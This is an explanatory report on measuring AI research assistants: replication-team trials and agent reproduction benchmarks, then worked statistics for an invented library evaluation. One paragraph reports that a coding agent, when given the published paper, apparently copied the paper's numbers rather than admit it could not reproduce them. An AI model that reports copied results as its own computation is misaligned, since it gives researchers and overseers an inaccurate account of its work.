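*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science. The institute randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study using the original data and code, look for errors, and propose further checks of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams could not read the article, data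 or code themselves and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance.

| Average result | Humans only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

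The teams assisted by ChatGPT had no clear advantage on any of these measures, and they found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The evidence for this last difference is weaker than its size suggests. A simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold, though the evidence is stronger after adjusting for differences between events and teams (p = 0.006). An evaluator who measured only whether teams reproduced the results would have missed this difference.

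The participants were real researchers, but they worked for one day on studies that somebody else had chosen. They earned co-authorship however well they did, so they had little reason to cheat and perhaps little reason to try hard. The organisers collected the teams' ChatGPT conversations but trusted the AI-led teams not to open the files. Six versions of ChatGPT were available at different times between the first training session and the last event, so the model also changed during the trial.

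Publication took much longer than the trial. The first version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, came out in January 2025, and the journal version followed in June 2026. By then, AI systems could do far more of this work alone. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers. The agents had to reproduce 221 results or identify them as impossible to reproduce. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

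The AI-led teams' 37% is best compared with the newer test's 78.0%, because both count whole papers. The comparison is still rough, because the newer test used different papers, had no human teams, and didn't restrict anyone to relaying instructions from a chatbot. It also didn't ask the agents to find errors in the studies, which was where the human-only teams had their clearest advantage over the assisted ones. The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone, but researchers working with today's agents may still not catch more major errors than researchers working without them.

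Ten of the 221 results could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. Both agents recognized all ten when they had only the data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten fell to 63.3%, apparently because it tended to copy the paper's number instead of reporting that it couldn't calculate one. Its overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5%, which hid this problem. A trial of AI checking should therefore include some studies that can't be reproduced, and report accuracy on them separately.

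### Time, quality and what people report

People who use AI often believe it helps them more than measurements show. Members of the AI-assisted replication teams said in focus groups that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams took 93 minutes on average to reproduce the results, compared with 82 for teams without it. That difference could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence of a speed-up. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by even more.

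At ICML, 76.3% of the reviewers who had used a language model said it saved them time, and 76.2% said it improved their reviews. The area chairs' ratings show at most a small improvement, and the trial didn't measure how long reviewing took. The reviewers could still be right that the model saved them time, even if it improved their reviews little or not at all, and for an unpaid reviewer with six papers to read, that may be reason enough to use one.

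A trial that measures only time or only quality can miss a benefit, because people choose how to use the time they save. Suppose the library's assistant would let a student finish the same review in 30 hours instead of 40. The student could stop at 30 hours, or use the other ten to read more papers and produce a better review, in which case a trial that recorded only hours would find no effect. The organisers can fix the time and compare quality, or fix a standard of quality and compare the time taken to reach it. If they fix neither, as in most real work, they have to measure both.

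Self-reports are still useful for finding out what people used the system for, what annoyed them and why they stopped using it. The library could ask students to log the start and end of each work session, including time spent checking the assistant's answers, and ask them at the end of term how much time they think the assistant saved. Comparing their estimates with the difference between the two groups' logged times would show how far the library can trust a cheaper survey the following year.

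## How many cases are needed and how to combine the evidence

A benchmark, an expert review and a field trial each cover a limited number of cases, so luck can explain part of any result. A few formulas show how large that part could be. Suppose a library is testing a literature-review assistant to decide whether to buy it. The example and all its results are invented.

### Twenty clean answers in a row

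The assistant answers 20 test requests without inventing a reference. It could still invent them fairly often. If it did so on 10% of requests, it would have a 12% chance of 20 clean answers (0.9^20). The 95% *upper bound* is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The exact bound is 14% after 20 trials without a failure and about 1% after 300. One failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%, and the library would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that an exact formula, unlike the 3/n shortcut, also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, for example, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.01, and the bound after 300 trials without a failure is 1.5%.

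The bound assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If the library's checker notices only half of the answers with invented references, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials with no failures noticed is about 2%.

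### Sixty questions in two forms

The library next asks the assistant each of 60 questions twice, once with the relevant papers supplied and once when it must find them itself.

| | Succeeds when it must find the sources | Fails when it must find them |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with sources supplied** | 44 | 11 |
| **Fails with sources supplied** | 2 | 3 |

The assistant succeeds on 55 questions with sources supplied and on 46 without, a gap of 15 percentage points. To test whether the gap could be chance, the library needs only the 13 questions on which the two forms gave different results. The assistant succeeds on 11 of these only with sources and on 2 only without. If supplying the sources made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (78 + 13 + 1)/2^13, or about 0.02.

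This is the exact McNemar test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) argues that it is too cautious and favours a version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. That version gives 0.013.

The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is

gap ± 1.96 × √[(d − gap²)/n]

where d is the share of questions on which the results differed, here 13/60. The interval runs from about 4 to 26 points. If the library had ignored the pairing and treated the two forms as separate tests, it would have run from 2 to 28.

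Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals of this kind are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely for a system that gets 20 out of 20, because the interval then has no width at all. For a single success rate p, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

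[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 55 successes out of 60, this method gives 82% to 96%, while the usual method gives 85% to 99%. The statistician Robert Newcombe's related method for paired gaps gives about 3 to 27 points instead of 4 to 26, so the library's conclusion doesn't depend on which method is used. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual method, but for tests with many questions, so the two sets of advice conflict less than the titles suggest.

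The library could have calculated beforehand how many questions it needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ (80% *power*), it needs about

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

With d at 13/60, that comes to 68 questions for a gap of 15 points, about 160 for 10 points and about 670 for 5 points. So 60 questions were slightly too few, even for a gap as large as the one the library found.

These intervals also assume that the 60 questions are a random sample of what readers ask. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. The second matters to the library because its readers will ask new questions.

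### More questions or more runs

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between runs of the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces the first kind, but only more questions can reduce the second.

Wang's example is HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two typical models answer each problem once and the tester compares only their averages, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. In most of the benchmarks Wang examined, the variation between runs was larger than the variation between questions, so repeating questions was worthwhile.

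Running each question more than once helps only up to a point. Miller calculates that if a model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores differed less between questions. A tester would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task and adding runs to the logic task.

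A model's "temperature" setting controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against lowering it just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test.

These formulas leave out other sources of error, such as the wording of the prompt and the choice of grader. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If the library's standard errors were half their true size, the correct interval for its gap would run from −7 to 37 points. The library can check for these errors by rewording some of the requests and having a second grader mark a sample.

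### Three reviewers for each report

The library then commissions 60 short literature reports on different topics. It randomly assigns 30 to the assistant, working alone, and 30 to librarians. Three specialists score each report out of 10 without knowing whether the assistant or a librarian wrote it, which makes 180 scores.

Those 180 scores contain less information than 180 independent ones, because a weak report tends to get low scores from all three reviewers:

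effective number of scores = actual number / [1 + (m − 1)r]

m is the number of scores per report, and r is the correlation between scores for the same report. With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the 180 scores give about as much information as 90 independent scores. If the reviewers always agreed, the 180 scores would give only as much as 60.

Suppose the assistant's reports average 6.5 and the librarians' 7.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for individual scores. If the library treats all 180 scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 0.9 points in the librarians' favor, and the assistant looks clearly worse. If it uses the effective number of 90, the interval runs from 1.1 points in the librarians' favor to 0.1 in the assistant's, so the difference could be due to chance.

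Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much. Ten per report would produce 600 scores, but these would be only as informative as about 109 independent scores, and adding more reviewers could never raise that figure above 120. Using 180 reports with one reviewer each would be better, though the library would still need a few reports with several reviewers to estimate the correlation between scores of the same report.

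Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions concern one text. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test of this kind, was three times the simple one, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions.

Clustering also affects the count of invented references. Suppose the assistant's 30 reports contain 1,200 references and all of them exist. If errors were independent, the rule of 3/n would give an upper bound of 0.25% per reference. But a report that goes wrong may contain several invented references, so it is safer to treat each report as one trial. With 30 trials, we can conclude only that the share of reports with an invented reference is probably below 10%.

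### A crossover trial with 24 researchers

Finally, 24 researchers each write two reports on different topics, one with the assistant and one without. The library draws lots for the order and the topics. It subtracts each person's hours with the assistant from their hours without it, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 hours. The smallest average saving that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is

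2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / √(number of people)

or 2.8 × 10/√24, which is about 5.7 hours. This is the same formula that Miller gives for comparing two models on a set of questions, and a correction for the small number of people raises the answer to about 6.0. To detect a saving half as large, the library would need four times as many researchers, or 96.

A parallel trial would need far more researchers, about 216, to detect the same 5.7-hour difference if individual researchers' times have a standard deviation of 15 hours.

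Suppose the average saving is 6 hours, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. If the average had been 4 hours and the interval just as wide, the interval would have included zero. That would have meant the trial was too small to tell whether the assistant saves time, not that it saves none.

### When the three results disagree

The assistant does much worse when it has to find its own sources, its reports may be worse than the librarians', and researchers who use it save time. The three tests measure different things, so the library should first work out how each result affects its decision, rather than count two results against the assistant and one in its favor.

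The 15-point gap is the difference between the assistant's performance under easier and harder conditions, so it shows where the assistant is weak but not whether researchers have anything better. The blind review compares librarians with the assistant working alone, but the library plans to give the assistant to researchers, who can correct its mistakes. The crossover trial is the only test of the planned use, so it should carry the most weight. However, it measured only time, and the researchers may have saved six hours by checking less.

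The library still needs to know how good the researchers' reports were. It already has all 48, so sending them to the blind reviewers would cost much less than another trial. Suppose it had decided in advance to accept a loss of no more than 1 point in quality. If the reports written with the assistant score 0.1 points lower, with an interval from 0.6 lower to 0.4 higher, the assistant passes. If they score 0.9 points lower, with an interval from 1.4 to 0.4 lower, it fails, because the loss could be more than 1 point. The library might then consider offering it only to researchers who already have their sources, since the benchmark suggests it is more dependable there, but that would need its own small trial.

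Average scores can also hide rare but serious mistakes. If missing a key paper adds 100 hours of later work, a saving of 6 hours per report disappears once the assistant causes such an omission in 6% of reports. If the saving is only 2 hours, the low end of the interval, it disappears at 2%. Even if none of the 24 reports written with the assistant missed a key paper, the true rate could be as high as 12%. The library would need about 50 reports without such an omission to rule out a rate of 6%, and about 150 to rule out 2%. It would therefore do better to buy a short subscription and check the first 150 reports than to sign a three-year contract.

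### Whether the cheap test predicts the expensive one

The library would like to judge future versions of the assistant by rerunning the 60 questions, which takes an afternoon, instead of repeating the trial. Exam scores failed to predict how the public would do with medical chatbots, so the library can't assume this will work. To find out, it needs both measures for the same cases, such as the assistant's benchmark score on each topic and the share of key papers in researchers' reports on that topic.

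The number of topics matters a great deal. To get a 95% interval for a correlation r, the evaluator converts it to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both ends back. For an observed correlation of 0.5:

| Topics | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With ten topics, the benchmark could be an excellent guide or a useless one. Noise makes even a good predictor look weaker:

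observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect relationship between the things they measure will show up as a correlation of only 0.6.

The library should then test the relationship on new topics. It could fit a line to half of the topics, use it to predict researchers' results on the rest, and compare the errors with those from always guessing the average. If the line does no better, the benchmark doesn't help predict researchers' results.

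A benchmark that shows which topics are hard may not show which version of the assistant is better. Checking whether it does requires benchmark and trial results for several versions, which few organisations will have at first. The library can build this record by running the benchmark alongside every trial it pays for.

*Best Practice* (2026) treats automated tests as useful for screening, alongside periodic human review. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union.

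### What to fix in advance

An evaluator who tries enough comparisons will find a difference somewhere. If the library compares the two groups in ten separate departments and no real difference exists in any of them, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free software package for comparing models, corrects for every comparison made, including those the user might prefer not to report.

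Holm's procedure is easy to do by hand. Suppose three departments have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The smallest has to be below 0.05/3, or 0.017, and it is. The next has to be below 0.05/2, or 0.025, and it isn't, so the procedure stops. Only the first department shows a significant difference, although all three p-values are below 0.05.

The library's specification already covers the main outcome, the unit of analysis, the assistant's version and settings, and the rule for buying. Before the test begins, the library should also write down:

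- the smallest difference that would change its decision
- the questions, the topics and the number of cases
- the grader, and how to score refusals, crashes and unfinished reports
- the statistical method
- the dates on which anyone may look at the results

Settings need particular care. Reuel and colleagues found that in 52% of cases where several organisations had published scores for the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

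The formulas also need estimates of d, r and the standard deviation. A small pilot can provide rough estimates and reveal unclear instructions, but if the library changes the questions or the scoring afterwards, it shouldn't include the pilot's cases in the final result. The International Network accepts that evaluators sometimes have to adjust prompts or rubrics during an evaluation, and asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

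### When to stop a test

The 14% bound for 20 answers without a failure applies only if the tester decided on 20 trials beforehand and counts every one, instead of starting again after each failure.

Checking a trial repeatedly causes a similar problem. If the library looks at the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, not 5%. A simple, slightly cautious remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of looks, here to p < 0.01. Another is to stop early only if the evidence is overwhelming, such as p < 0.001, and otherwise wait until the end.

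A rule for stopping because of harm can require much less evidence. The library might pause the trial as soon as one researcher submits a report with an invented reference, even though a single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Pausing delays the trial by a few days, which the library can use to find out what went wrong.

### When a new version needs a new test

In a report on monitoring AI systems after adoption, NIST (2026) lists how often to re-evaluate, what should trigger a re-evaluation and when to stop among the field's open questions, so the library has to set its own rule. It could rerun the benchmark whenever the vendor announces a change to the model, the search database or the built-in instructions, and at least once a term because vendors don't announce every change. It would repeat the blind review if the benchmark score moved by more than an agreed amount or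 the reports began to look different. It would need to repeat the trial if the new version changed how people work, for instance by writing whole drafts instead of suggesting papers, or if a much better free alternative became available to researchers.

A good comparison of two versions starts with a check on the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two such checks. The evaluator first compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and then makes a change with a known effect to see whether the test detects it. For the second check, the library could block the assistant from half of its databases. If the score barely moves, the benchmark is unlikely to detect a subtler decline.

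Finding "no significant difference" doesn't mean that the new version is as good as the old one. Suppose the library will tolerate a decline of up to 10 points. On the 60 questions without supplied sources, the old version alone succeeds on six and the new version alone on three. This 5-point fall could easily be chance, but the 90% interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3, so a decline of more than 10 points is still possible. (A 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error at the lower end, the only end that matters here.) If the versions were equally good, the library would need about 90 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a decline that large.

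The library has to use the same grader for both versions, or it won't know whether the assistant changed or the marking did. If the grading model's vendor updates it too, the library should use the updated grader to mark the old answers again.

### Monitoring after adoption

Once researchers are using the assistant, nobody has an answer key for their questions. Participants in NIST's workshops named the lack of dependable correct answers as an obstacle to monitoring. They also said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Complaints are still worth reading, but they need to be measured as a share of all reports. Five complaints in a month with 100 reports is a rate of 5%, while eight in a month with 400 is a rate of 2%. Lin and colleagues describe the same weakness in US crash reports for automated cars, which don't record how far the cars drove. They also note that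 the data sometimes include several reports of one crash.

Checking a random sample solves most of this. Suppose 10% of reports had a serious error during the trial, and a librarian now checks 30 randomly chosen reports each month. The library investigates if seven or more have one. If the error rate is still 10%, the check will raise a false alarm in about 2.6% of months, which means a 27% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate has doubled to 20%, the check has a 39% chance of detecting the increase in any one month and a 78% chance within three months.

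A library that finds three months too slow can check more reports, or it can investigate at six errors instead of seven, though the lower threshold would raise the rate of false alarms to about 7% a month. After an alarm, the library should investigate rather than cancel the subscription, because the cause could be a new version of the assistant or a new group of students with harder topics. It can tell these apart by rerunning the original 60 questions.

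The library can reduce the monthly checks after a long stable period, but it should restore them when the assistant's version or users change. It should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant, such as an error rate above 20% for two months running that the vendor can't explain or fix.
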